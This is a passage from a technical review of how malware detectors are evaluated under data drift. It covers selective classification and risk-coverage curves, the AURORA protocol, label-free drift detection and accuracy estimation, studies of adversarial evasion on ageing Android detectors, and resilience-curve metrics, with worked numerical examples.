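By the fourth period, detector A's F1 is down to 0.50, but its operator can't know this until someone has worked out which of that period's files were malicious, which may take months or never happen. Until then, the operator has only the model's confidence in each answer. If confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, the operator can send the low-confidence files to an analyst and accept the model's answers for the rest. This is called selective classification, and the share of files the model still classifies is its coverage. It works only if wrong answers continue to get lower confidence than right ones as the data change.

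### Risk-coverage curves

Selective risk is the error rate among the cases a model still answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it as the expected error on accepted cases divided by the coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots this rate as the model answers more cases, starting with those it is most confident about.

Suppose two models each make ten predictions and get two wrong, so both have an accuracy of 0.8. The first model's errors are its two least confident predictions, and the second model's errors are its two most confident.

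| Coverage | Risk, errors least confident | Risk, errors most confident |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An operator who can review two cases in ten would catch every error from the first model and none from the second.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. With ten predictions, averaging the risks at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% gives 0.03 for the first model and 0.49 for the second. A model that declines cases at random has an expected risk of 0.20 at every coverage, so its expected area is also 0.20.

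Even a perfect ranking has an area above zero, because at full coverage the model has to answer the cases it gets wrong. Researchers therefore often subtract the area for a perfect ranking of the same predictions. This excess area is 0 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. It is meant to measure ranking quality independently of accuracy, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites several studies showing that it does not. For example, if confidence is pure noise, the excess area is 0.17 for a model with two errors in ten but 0.09 for a model with one.

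The same work objects to averaging selective risk at all. An error in the most confident prediction affects the risk at every coverage and adds 0.29 to the area in the example, while an error in the least confident prediction adds only 0.01. The work proposes dividing accepted errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases, which gives areas of 0.03 and 0.19 for the two models. The better weighting depends on the use. Herzog and colleagues prefer the ordinary area because no review will catch the errors a model is most confident about, and they found that malware detectors ranked in much the same order by either area.

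*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models are equally accurate, one has the better risk-coverage curve throughout if and only if it also has the better ROC curve for telling its own errors from its correct answers. The risk-coverage curve still has a practical advantage over the ROC curve because it shows coverage, which determines how much work is left for people.

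An operator with a fixed tolerance for errors may not need the area. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, also reports the coverage a model can reach at a target risk. At a target risk of 10%, the first model in the example can answer 80% of cases and the second none.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. A model can be calibrated without giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers, and vice versa.

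If a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to all ten predictions and gets eight right, it is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to find the two errors. Another model might assign 0.52 to its eight correct answers and 0.51 to its two errors. It is badly calibrated because it is right far more often than its confidence implies, but discarding its two least confident answers removes both errors.

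Recalibration usually stretches or shrinks the confidence scale without changing the order of the cases, so it can't repair a bad ranking. An operator needs calibration to estimate accuracy from average confidence, but choosing which cases to decline requires a good ranking.

### The AURORA protocol

AURORA, the framework by Herzog and colleagues, tests whether the confidence of Android malware detectors stays useful over years of drift. They first released it in 2025 and have revised it substantially since. The current version simulates a security team that can review a fixed number of apps each month:

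1. At the start of the month, the team pools the detector's uncertainty scores from the previous six months. This requires no labels.
2. It sets a threshold that would have declined the quota, on average, in each of those months. For a quota of 400, the threshold is the 2,400th-highest score in the pool.
3. During the month, the detector declines every app that scores above the threshold. The tester then calculates F1 on the apps it accepted.

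Each month, the detector also receives labels for a fixed number of apps, those with its most uncertain predictions, and retrains on them. This number equals the quota for declined apps, but the labelled apps can differ from the declined ones.

The main experiment uses an extended version of Chow and colleagues' dataset of Google Play apps. Ten detectors and four versions of Transcendent, a method for declining to classify drifted cases, were trained on 67,953 apps from 2021. The results cover 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024, with five runs per detector and budgets of 50, 100, 200 or 400 labels a month. Two of the detectors, HCC and CADE, were each tested with two confidence scores, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of score when the predictions are identical.

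The table gives a selection of results for a budget of 400, which is 11.7% of a month's apps on average.

| Detector and confidence score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Apps declined | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, class probability | 0.385 | 0.311 | 9.9% | 0.045 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent (five-fold) | 0.384 | 0.454 | 11.4% | 0.047 |
| HCC, class probability | 0.391 | 0.258 | 10.2% | 0.054 |
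| HCC, fit with similar training apps | 0.391 | 0.432 | 16.2% | 0.071 |
| CADE, class probability | 0.383 | 0.027 | 23.6% | 0.070 |
| CADE, distance from known groups | 0.383 | 0.425 | 12.7% | 0.082 |

Declining the most uncertain apps lowered F1 on the remaining ones for nine of the 16 combinations of detector and score. DeepDrebin had the best error ranking, yet its F1 dropped by 7 points. HCC's second score ranked errors worse than its first but raised F1 instead of lowering it.

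This happens because F1 depends on which correct decisions are declined, as well as how many errors are. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, catches 60 and raises 40 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.60. It then declines 100 apps, including 20 of the missed malicious apps and 20 of the false alarms. The error rate among accepted apps falls from 8% to 4.4%, but the change in F1 depends on the other 60 declined apps, which the detector had classified correctly. F1 rises to 0.75 if all 60 are harmless, but drops to 0.50 if 40 of them are malicious. A detector that is unsure mainly about the apps it flags will therefore lower its F1 by declining them, even if many of its flags are wrong.

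A lower F1 on accepted apps doesn't mean the whole system does worse, because an analyst may correctly identify the malware among the declined ones. Herzog and colleagues do not measure the system's performance after that review. The F1 on accepted apps matters most where nobody reviews declined apps promptly.

CADE's score of 0.027 is an extreme case. Many apps receive the same class probability, so no threshold can meet the quota closely, and the detector accepted fewer than 20 apps in 31 of the 150 monthly tests. The F1 figure excludes those months. CADE's distance score relies on errors lying far from known groups of apps, but the 1% of predictions it rates most certain are wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the overall error rate.

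A more direct test of the ranking is the share of a month's errors found among the 400 apps the detector is least sure of. Picking 400 apps at random would find 11.7% of the errors. The best detector found 30.6% and the worst 17.2%, so confidence was informative, but reviewing those apps would still have missed most errors.

### Confidence that decays while F1 holds up

A model's confidence can become less reliable without any drop in F1. Herzog and colleagues track the probability that a randomly chosen error receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On AndroZoo, one of three older collections they also tested, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month when it received 50 labels a month. Over the same period, this probability fell from 0.76 to 0.46, so by the end its uncertainty scores were slightly worse than guessing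 at identifying errors.

On the main dataset, F1 fell for every detector, and the ranking of errors worsened for 13 of the 16 combinations. HCC's two scores again diverged on identical predictions, with one staying at about 0.65 and the other falling from 0.62 to 0.48.

F1 was only weakly correlated with the quality of the error ranking on this dataset, so the confidence measures add information that F1 lacks. They were less necessary on two of the older collections, where DeepDrebin or its Transcendent version usually had the best F1 and the best error ranking.

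### A comparison that changed after revision

The January 2026 version of AURORA covered four detectors and three collections, and used different measures of declining to classify apps. One was the area under a risk curve based on F1 instead of the error rate. Another added up the sizes of all the changes in F1 caused by declining cases and measured what share was improvement. A third measured how far the number of declined apps differed from the quota.

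It compared Drebin with a version of CADE, which had F1 scores of 71% and 69% and were almost equally volatile. Declining to classify some apps changed both detectors' F1 scores, but improvements made up 89% of that change for Drebin and only 1% for CADE. CADE also exceeded its quota by 514 apps a month. The two detectors therefore seemed very different to operate, despite their similar F1 and volatility.

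The current version recalculates the metrics from stored predictions, and the contrast is much smaller. With 50 labels a month on the Transcendent collection, declining cases leaves Drebin's F1 unchanged and lowers CADE's by 3.3 points. CADE no longer exceeds its quota on average, declining 2.7% of apps when 4.0% are allowed.

The threshold may explain much of the change. A reviewer of a later draft found that its text described monthly recalibration, but its code set the threshold once and never updated it. If the January version did the same, the fixed threshold would partly explain CADE's excess. On the main dataset, too, HCC's second score gains 14.6 points of F1 with a fixed threshold, compared with 4.1 points with monthly updates, but it gets the larger gain only by declining 38% of all apps.

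Herzog and colleagues have dropped all three measures as headline metrics. The area under an F1-based curve is hard to interpret because F1 over a set of cases is not an average of scores for individual cases. The share of improvement is undefined when declining never changes F1, and the plain change in F1 is easier to interpret. The deviation from the quota depends on the number of apps that arrive as well as on the detector's confidence. In the main experiment, arrivals fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700. A detector that declined a constant 7.1% of apps would go from declining 400 a month to 121, and would appear to drift from its quota even if its confidence had not changed.

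The framework covers only natural drift, so it does not show what happens when an attacker tries to make a detector confidently wrong. All the results are for Android apps described by one family of features, and the simulation assumes that analysts label apps immediately and correctly. Detectors also learn from the apps they classify with the least confidence, and no comparison group learned from randomly chosen apps. The experiments therefore can't separate how well confidence finds errors from how well it chooses training examples. The framework's many metrics often disagree, which led one reviewer to complain that adding more made the choice of detector less clear.

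### Drift detectors

A drift detector raises an alarm when the stream of cases changes. The most common kind tracks the model's error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) explains that this requires true labels immediately, which malware analysts rarely have. The alternative is to compare the features of new cases with those of older ones.

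Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, used this second kind to decide when to retrain. They took 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50. They then compared three detectors:

- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the apps in one batch. If the ratio of apps outside it to apps inside changes by more than a set amount in a later batch, the detector raises an alarm.
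- A clustering method groups the apps in two neighbouring batches and measures how clearly the groups separate. A large change in this measure from one pair of batches to the next triggers an alarm.
- Maximum mean discrepancy is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution.

With the first detector, if 5 of 50 apps fall outside the boundary in the first batch, the ratio is 5/45, or 0.11. If 20 fall outside in the next batch, the ratio rises to 20/30, or 0.67.

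Retraining only after an alarm gave almost the same accuracy as retraining on every batch, with far fewer new models, and the one-class method generally did best. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than malware detection because the classifiers had to tell one malware family from another, and only one of the two families changed over time. Each test set had 40 apps, and Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on those same apps, which they acknowledge makes the results an upper bound. Retraining the classifier after an alarm also still requires labels.

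False alarms are a practical problem because operators run these tests repeatedly. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day cycles with five common detectors on census income data. The population stability index, which compares how cases are spread over a set of ranges, often raised false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 cases.

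*What Changed?* (2026) calls such repeated testing invalid under continuous monitoring and uses a test that remains valid however often the operator checks it. In the paper's experiments, this test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect real drift. The paper also compares detectors after adjusting each to give no false alarms on unchanging data. Without such an adjustment, an oversensitive detector can look better just because it catches more drift.

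An alarm may correctly detect a shift that does no harm, such as a covariate shift in which the features change but the classifier works as well as before. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, a method designed to flag harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. D3M's statistical guarantees depend on certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied more between runs than those of alternatives.

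No detector that works without labels can catch the opposite failure, in which the right answers change but the features do not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrated this with loan data. One test altered applicants' incomes and debts, while another made the same changes and also flipped between 2% and 20% of the records of who had defaulted. Every label-free measure necessarily gave exactly the same reading in both tests, in all ten periods, because these measures depend only on features and predictions.

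In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot found that drift detectors can respond to attacks quite differently from the classifiers they accompany.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

After an alarm, the operator still has to estimate how accurate the model is now. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. If confidence averages 0.9 on this month's cases, accuracy should be about 90%. This estimate is reliable only if the model is still calibrated on the new data.

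Another approach, importance weighting, estimates current accuracy from older cases with known answers, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose a detector is 95% accurate on games and 70% accurate on banking apps. When games make up 80% of apps, its overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$. If the mix shifts to half and half, the estimate falls to 0.825. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. If fraudulent banking apps start to imitate honest ones, the 70% figure and the estimate based on it are out of date.

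Other methods make different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the share of each class to change together with a few features. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating accuracy on new data is impossible without assumptions about the shift, and that no method works for every kind of shift. For example, in a two-class problem, two possible future datasets could contain identical files with opposite labels. A model that is 90% accurate on one would be 10% accurate on the other, but any estimate based only on the files must be the same for both.

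*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, which estimates a model's performance from its confidence scores and reduces the error in estimated classification accuracy by 36.4% compared with existing methods. This reduction is relative, so an estimate that was off by 10 percentage points would now be off by about 6. The paper recommends using MOVAL to inform deployment decisions, though MOVAL cannot guarantee safety.

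A few true labels remove much of the need for assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a second model to guess the missing labels, then corrects the bias in those guesses with a few real ones. Suppose the deployed model's error rate over 10,000 cases is 5% when measured against the guessed labels. On 200 cases that an analyst has checked, the error rate is 4% against the guessed labels but 10% against the true ones. Adding the 6-point difference to the 5% gives a corrected estimate of 11%. Poor guesses don't bias this estimate if the checked cases are representative.

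*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) addresses how to choose which cases to check when errors are rare and labels are expensive. The method divides cases into groups, samples more heavily where errors seem likely, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a model is confident about 900 cases and unsure about 100, and an analyst checks 50 random cases from each group, finding one error among the confident cases and 15 among the unsure ones. The raw error rate is 16%, but weighting each group by its share of all cases gives $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048$, or 4.8%. Marsigli proves that, under mild conditions, combining groups with weighted sampling gives unbiased estimates with a smaller average squared error than either technique alone.

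This works only if every case has some chance of being selected. A team that labels only the 400 apps its detector is least sure of, as in AURORA, can use those labels for retraining, but it can't use them to estimate how often the detector is confidently wrong, however it weights them.

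## Attack and drift measured together

The tests of detectors A, B and C have so far used altered current files and unaltered later files, but no altered later files. In practice, an attacker may target a detector that is already three years old. Its accuracy on altered files will probably be lower than when it was new. The detector may misclassify more files even without an attack, the files it still classifies correctly may have become easier to alter so that it gets them wrong, or both. If only the first is true, the buyer has an ordinary drift problem. The second is a separate weakness that a test of age or attack alone would miss.

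### Natural drift, adapting attackers and altered files

Some drift has nothing to do with attackers. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), a thesis written with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, gives the example of the COVID-19 crisis, which changed the economy and therefore the data that financial models receive. On Android, new system functions and programming habits change what harmless apps look like.

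Attackers also cause drift. If enough malware writers rework their programs to evade detectors, malware as a whole changes, which also affects detectors that none of them tried to evade. *LAMDA* (2025), an Android malware benchmark, ranks this adaptation as the most significant cause of drift, ahead of system updates and developers' habits. Attacks can change very quickly. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, cite a finding that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in network security as permanent, partly adversarial, and present in background traffic as well as in attacks.

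Altering a single file to get past one detector doesn't change the population of files unless many attackers do it.

A collection of old malware mixes the first two causes because it records what attackers released but not why. It will include programs written to evade the detectors of their day, but hardly any written to evade the detector being tested. To measure the effects of both age and attack, a tester therefore has to alter the later files as well as those from the training period. This gives four accuracy scores, with and without an attack for each period.

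### When an older model counts as easier to attack

Whether an attack seems to have become more damaging over time depends on how its effect is measured. Suppose a detector's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.80 over several years, and its accuracy under attack falls from 0.70 to 0.57. The gap between the two shrinks from 0.25 to 0.23, so the attack seems slightly less damaging. But the attack now flips 28.8% of the detector's right answers, up from 26.3%. If we compare error rates instead, the attack seems much less damaging than before, because the error rate under attack has gone from 6 times the ordinary rate to 2.15 times.

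| Comparison | When new | Years later | Easier to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to the attack | 0.25 | 0.23 | Slightly less |
| Share of right answers the attack flips | 0.26 | 0.29 | Slightly more |
| Errors under attack for every error without one | 6.0 | 2.2 | Much less |

All three rows use the same four scores, so a claim that drift "amplifies" an attack means little until the scale is stated.

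The same difficulty arises without an attacker. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares a model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 on shifted data with one whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is still more accurate, but the paper would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14. To account for each model's starting accuracy, the paper defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on unshifted data, based on the trend across other models.

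A tester could treat age the same way, by comparing the old detector with new detectors that are also 0.80 accurate on unaltered files. If the new detectors score about 0.57 under the same attack, the old detector is no easier to attack than its accuracy would suggest. If they score 0.65, age has made the old detector easier to attack.

Without such a comparison group, the share of correct answers that the attack flips is probably the best of the three measures for answering the question, since it leaves out files the detector gets wrong anyway. But the files counted change from one measurement to the next. Drift may already have caused the detector to get the borderline files wrong, leaving the ones that are hardest to flip. The share would then fall even though the detector had not improved.

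### A study of Android apps from 2008 to 2020

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), by researchers at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida, measured all four scores on KronoDroid, a dataset of Android apps sorted by year. One part of the dataset covers apps run on real phones (36,755 harmless and 41,382 malicious). The other part covers apps run on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone (35,246 harmless and 28,745 malicious). The researchers described each app in two ways. The 166 static features record what the app declares, such as the permissions it requests, and the 288 dynamic features count the system calls it makes while running.

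They trained seven types of model: random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and four kinds of neural network. Each went through three protocols:

- Same year: train and test on different apps from one year.
- Cross-year: train on one year and test on later years without updating the model.
- Expanding window: train on all data up to a given year and test on later apps.

The researchers attacked these seven models indirectly. They trained a simple stand-in model, a logistic regression, on the same data, altered the apps' features to fool it, and gave the altered features to the seven models. One attack, FGSM, takes a single step in the direction that most increases the stand-in's error. The other, SPSA, estimates that direction from small random changes and takes 50 steps. The researchers capped the number of features each attack could change and allowed only possible values,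 meaning 0 or 1 for a permission and a whole number for a count of system calls.

Rounding to possible values removed most of SPSA's changes, and its success rate was zero in every cross-year setting. The researchers warn against treating the zero rate as evidence of robustness and rely mainly on FGSM, which still changed four or five features per app after rounding.

They then compared each result with the same-year baseline. For a model trained on year $i$ and tested on year $j$, let $AA$ be accuracy under attack and $ASR$ the share of originally right answers that the attack flips. The study's three measures are

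$$\text{RobustDrop} = AA_{i,i} - AA_{i,j}, \qquad \Delta ASR = ASR_{i,j} - ASR_{i,i}, \qquad AAF = \frac{ASR_{i,j}}{ASR_{i,i}}.$$

The Adversarial Amplification Factor (AAF) includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. The detector in the worked example has a RobustDrop of 0.13, a change in attack success rate of 0.02 and an AAF of 1.09. If the success rates were calculated over all test cases instead, the AAF would be $0.43/0.30 = 1.43$.

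These are the cross-year results under FGSM. The last column is the rank correlation between RobustDrop and the number of years separating the training and test data.

| Apps and features | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | RobustDrop | Median AAF | Correlation with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.222 | 0.105 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Real phones, static | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.182 | 0.096 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
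| Emulator, dynamic | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.003 | 0.180 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Real phones, dynamic | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.002 | 0.169 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The correlations show that older models do worse under attack, but not that they are easier to attack. RobustDrop is largest for the dynamic features, where the attack flips at most 0.3% of correct answers and lowers accuracy by about a percentage point. Almost all of the drop in those two rows must come from ordinary drift. RobustDrop equals the loss of ordinary accuracy plus any change in how much accuracy the attack removes. In the worked example, that is $0.15 - 0.02 = 0.13$. RobustDrop should therefore be reported alongside the loss of ordinary accuracy.

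The AAF avoids this confusion but creates another, since it is the same when a success rate goes from 0.002 to 0.004 as when it goes from 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers advise against interpreting it when the baseline rate is close to zero, as it is for the dynamic features. For the static features, where FGSM succeeds fairly often, the median AAF is almost exactly 1, which means that in the typical comparison the attack worked about as well on an old model as on a new one.

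There is some evidence that attacks and drift interact. In several settings, accuracy under attack fell more steeply than ordinary accuracy, mainly for models trained on the earliest years of data with static features. The attack success rate also rose for some of these models. The researchers suggest that drift may leave later apps closer to the boundary between the classes, so a small change is enough to push them across. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not establish it.

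The figures in the table can't be combined to answer the question. On the emulator's static features, accuracy falls by 0.309 under attack, but the attack's success rate is only 0.222. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of answers flipped, so neither a single test nor averages over the same tests could produce these figures. Each column probably reports medians calculated separately.

A median AAF of 1 also leaves room for many models above it, so the results don't rule out amplification.

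### Altered features and working programs

The study altered lists of features but did not build modified apps. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why changing a list can differ from changing an app. To add a permission or a system function to the list, an attacker has to put the corresponding code into the app, and removing one may break the malware. Simonetto found similar problems in banking data, where an attack that ignores how features relate can produce a customer whose smallest transaction is larger than their average transaction.

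Allowing impossible changes makes an attack look stronger than it is. Transferring the attack from a stand-in model makes it look weaker, because an attacker who could query the real model or see inside it would not be limited to changes that fool a logistic regression. The two errors may not cancel out, so the study's success rates are neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a real attacker would achieve.

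In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a Windows malware detector that is realigned to new malware every month using a small number of labels. The success rate depended heavily on the threat model. An attacker with full access to the model who altered its input features succeeded every time, while one who could see only the detector's score and had to keep the program working succeeded 13% of the time. These attackers differed in both knowledge and permitted changes, so the gap can't be attributed solely to the requirement to keep the program working. The results do show that a detector can keep up with drift and still be highly vulnerable to one kind of attack.

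The Android study is also limited because about half of its apps are malicious, far above a realistic 10%, and because it measures accuracy under attack on altered harmless apps as well as altered malware.

### Evidence from network traffic and images

Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, altered real network packets to avoid creating impossible features. They tested 48 intrusion detectors on traffic from an organization with more than 300 computers, once over 8 days and once over 4 years. Their "blind" attacker can't see the detector and doesn't know that drift has weakened it. The altered traffic lowered the detection rate under drift, but some alterations backfired.

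If drift has already caused a detector to miss some malicious traffic, changing that traffic can make it detectable again, in which case the attacker would have done better to leave it unchanged.

In both studies, attacks usually made a drifting detector's results worse, by an amount that depended on the model, the features and the kind of alteration. Neither study supports a fixed amplification factor that a buyer could apply to the score a detector had when new. Drift also does not necessarily protect a detector against an existing attack. In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023), an attack remained effective when applied to newer malware and classifiers trained on older data.

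Results for images are more reassuring. *RobustBench* found that models with higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher accuracy under attack on shifted versions of it, although a ranking can hold even if every model's score falls. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) trained robust models on several kinds of image and found that both their measured and certified robustness carried over to a kind they had not seen.

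*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) shows that stable ordinary accuracy does not guarantee stable accuracy under attack. It changed the distribution of images while preserving their meaning, then trained new models on each version. Ordinary accuracy stayed stable, but the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack did not. Because the models were new each time, the results do not measure how a model ages. They are also weak evidence about malware, because none of the image shifts came from opponents adapting to a detector.

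### How much retraining restores

In the Android study, retraining on all past data helped models that used static features and harmed those that used dynamic ones. Each cell gives two results under FGSM, first cross-year and then expanding-window.

| Apps and features | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | 0.807 → 0.827 | 0.498 → 0.563 | 0.222 → 0.256 | 0.105 → 0.036 |
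| Real phones, static | 0.861 → 0.874 | 0.596 → 0.615 | 0.182 → 0.236 | 0.096 → 0.014 |
| Emulator, dynamic | 0.743 → 0.605 | 0.728 → 0.572 | 0.003 → 0.031 | 0.180 → 0.227 |
| Real phones, dynamic | 0.782 → 0.693 | 0.773 → 0.666 | 0.002 → 0.026 | 0.169 → 0.187 |

Measured by RobustDrop, retraining recovered 66% of the loss under attack for static features on the emulator and 85% on real phones. Accuracy under attack rose by only 0.065 on the emulator and 0.019 on real phones, which is 62% and 20% of the original drops. The large discrepancy on real phones probably arises because each protocol has its own same-year baseline, so RobustDrop can shrink when the baseline gets worse. For example, in another of the study's tests, training on only the latest three years lowered accuracy under attack on real phones from 0.596 to 0.530, yet RobustDrop fell from 0.096 to 0.068, a lower score that counts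 as an improvement.

Ordinary accuracy with static features rose by 0.020 and 0.013. The tables give no same-year accuracy, so they don't show what share of the drop in ordinary accuracy retraining recovered.

According to the study's text, retraining reduces attack success, but its table shows a higher success rate after retraining in all four rows. The median AAF for static features also rises, to 1.81 on the emulator and 1.31 on real phones. Retrained models classified more altered apps correctly, but the attack seems to have flipped a larger share of their otherwise correct answers.

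On real phones, models with static features trained on 3,747 apps sampled from all past years had an accuracy under attack of 0.642, compared with 0.615 for models trained on all 25,386, so the gains did not come simply from having more data. For dynamic features, the researchers' explanation that old data dilutes newer patterns can't be complete, because models trained on only the latest three years also did worse than models that were never updated.

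Updating a model can weaken its defences against attack. McFadden and colleagues took Android malware detectors that had been hardened through adversarial training and updated them with newly labelled apps. The updates recovered the performance lost to drift but made the detectors less robust to attack. A modified update procedure preserved both performance and robustness.

Li and colleagues had similar success adding altered programs to the retraining data. Adding altered versions of only the recent malware cut the success rate of the attack on working programs from 13% to 5.1%, with little change in how much unaltered malware the detector caught. Adding altered versions of the older malware as well cut the rate to 3.2%, but detection fell by 32–44% and training took about 77 times as much computation. Neither method protected the detector against the attacker with full access.

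## Recovery after a disruption

Engineers who study infrastructure such as power grids use a resilience curve to measure how long a system takes to recover after a failure. The figures for detectors A, B and C do not show how long a company would go without proper protection after one of them failed. The retraining experiments on Android apps do not show this either, because they compare models with and without updates and leave out the time an update takes.

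### The resilience curve

A resilience curve plots a system's performance before, during and after a shock. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) divides the curve into four stages: Plan (before the shock), Absorb (while performance falls or stays low), Recover (while it climbs) and Adapt (once it has settled). The paper cites two models as dominant. The resilience triangle, in which performance drops at once and then climbs back, comes from a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues on how communities withstand earthquakes. The resilience trapezoid, from a 2017 paper by Panteli and colleagues on power systems, adds a period in which performance stays low before it recovers.

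Four quantities describe the performance curve: the score $p(t)$ at time $t$, the target level $T$, the time $t_0$ of the shock, and the time $t_1$ when performance has settled again.

- Depth is the largest shortfall, $T - \min p(t)$.
- Time to recover is $t_1 - t_0$.
- Level regained is the score at which performance settles, $p(t_1)$.
- Total loss is the area between the target and the curve, $\int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big(T - p(t)\big)\,dt$.

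Suppose two models each have a target of 0.90. Model D (for deep) falls to 0.50 and returns to 0.90 at a steady rate over two weeks. Model L (for long) falls to 0.80, stays there for four weeks and then returns to 0.90 at once.

| Model | Depth | Time to recover | Level regained | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.40 | 2 weeks | 0.90 | 0.4 × 2 / 2 = 0.4 score-weeks |
| L | 0.10 | 4 weeks | 0.90 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 score-weeks |

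If the score is accuracy and 10,000 files arrive each week, each model makes 4,000 more mistakes than it would have made at the target level. A company whose only costs come from mistakes has no reason to prefer either model. A company that has to shut the system down when accuracy is below 0.75 should prefer L, because D spends a week and a quarter below that level. However, L's drop is harder to notice. If analysts check 20 files a day, they normally find about two errors. D's drop raises that to about ten on the first day, but L's raises it only to about four, which may not stand out because an ordinary day produces four or more errors about 13% of the time.

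Total loss is an area, like AUT, so it also fails to capture the shape of the performance curve. Dividing it by the length of the disruption makes it more misleading. Strzoda and colleagues use several measures, including actual performance as a share of expected performance from the shock to full recovery. On this measure, D scores 1.4/1.8, or 0.78, and L scores 3.2/3.6, or 0.89. L scores higher only because its disruption lasts longer. Over the same four weeks, both would score 0.89.

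Total loss also has to be calculated up to a set date. If a model settles at 0.85 and never gets back to 0.90, it loses another 0.05 score-weeks every week, and a calculation that stops when the curve levels off leaves this out. The recovered level therefore has to be reported separately. *RESMETRIC* reports it as a share of the level before the dip and as the share of the drop that was recovered. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and returns to 0.85 has regained 94% of its old level and recovered 88% of the drop. If it had fallen only to 0.80 before returning to 0.85, the first figure would still be 94%, but the second would be 50%.

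### Whether a frozen model can recover

A frozen model's parameters no longer change. If a frozen malware detector misses a new family, it will keep missing that family until someone replaces the detector. Its score can rise again only if the data change back.

The faulty measurements in Tjhay and colleagues' power grid simulations are temporary, so a frozen model's score could recover once the readings are correct again. That recovery would come from the sensor repair, which would equally end the disruption for any other model using the same readings. The choice of model affects how far the score falls, but usually not how long it stays low.

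Memory can affect how a frozen model recovers. A model that reads the last hour of measurements still has bad readings in its input for an hour after the fault is repaired, while one that reads only the latest value recovers immediately. An agent built on a frozen language model can also detect that an action failed and try another.

*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness, which engineers design in beforehand, from resilience, which depends on adapting during operation. It also describes three meanings of resilience in earlier work: enduring a disturbance with little change (inertia), returning quickly to the original state (elasticity), and reorganizing to cope with new conditions (plasticity). A frozen classifier can have inertia, and perhaps elasticity if the disturbance passes, but it can't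 have the plasticity that a permanent change in the data requires.

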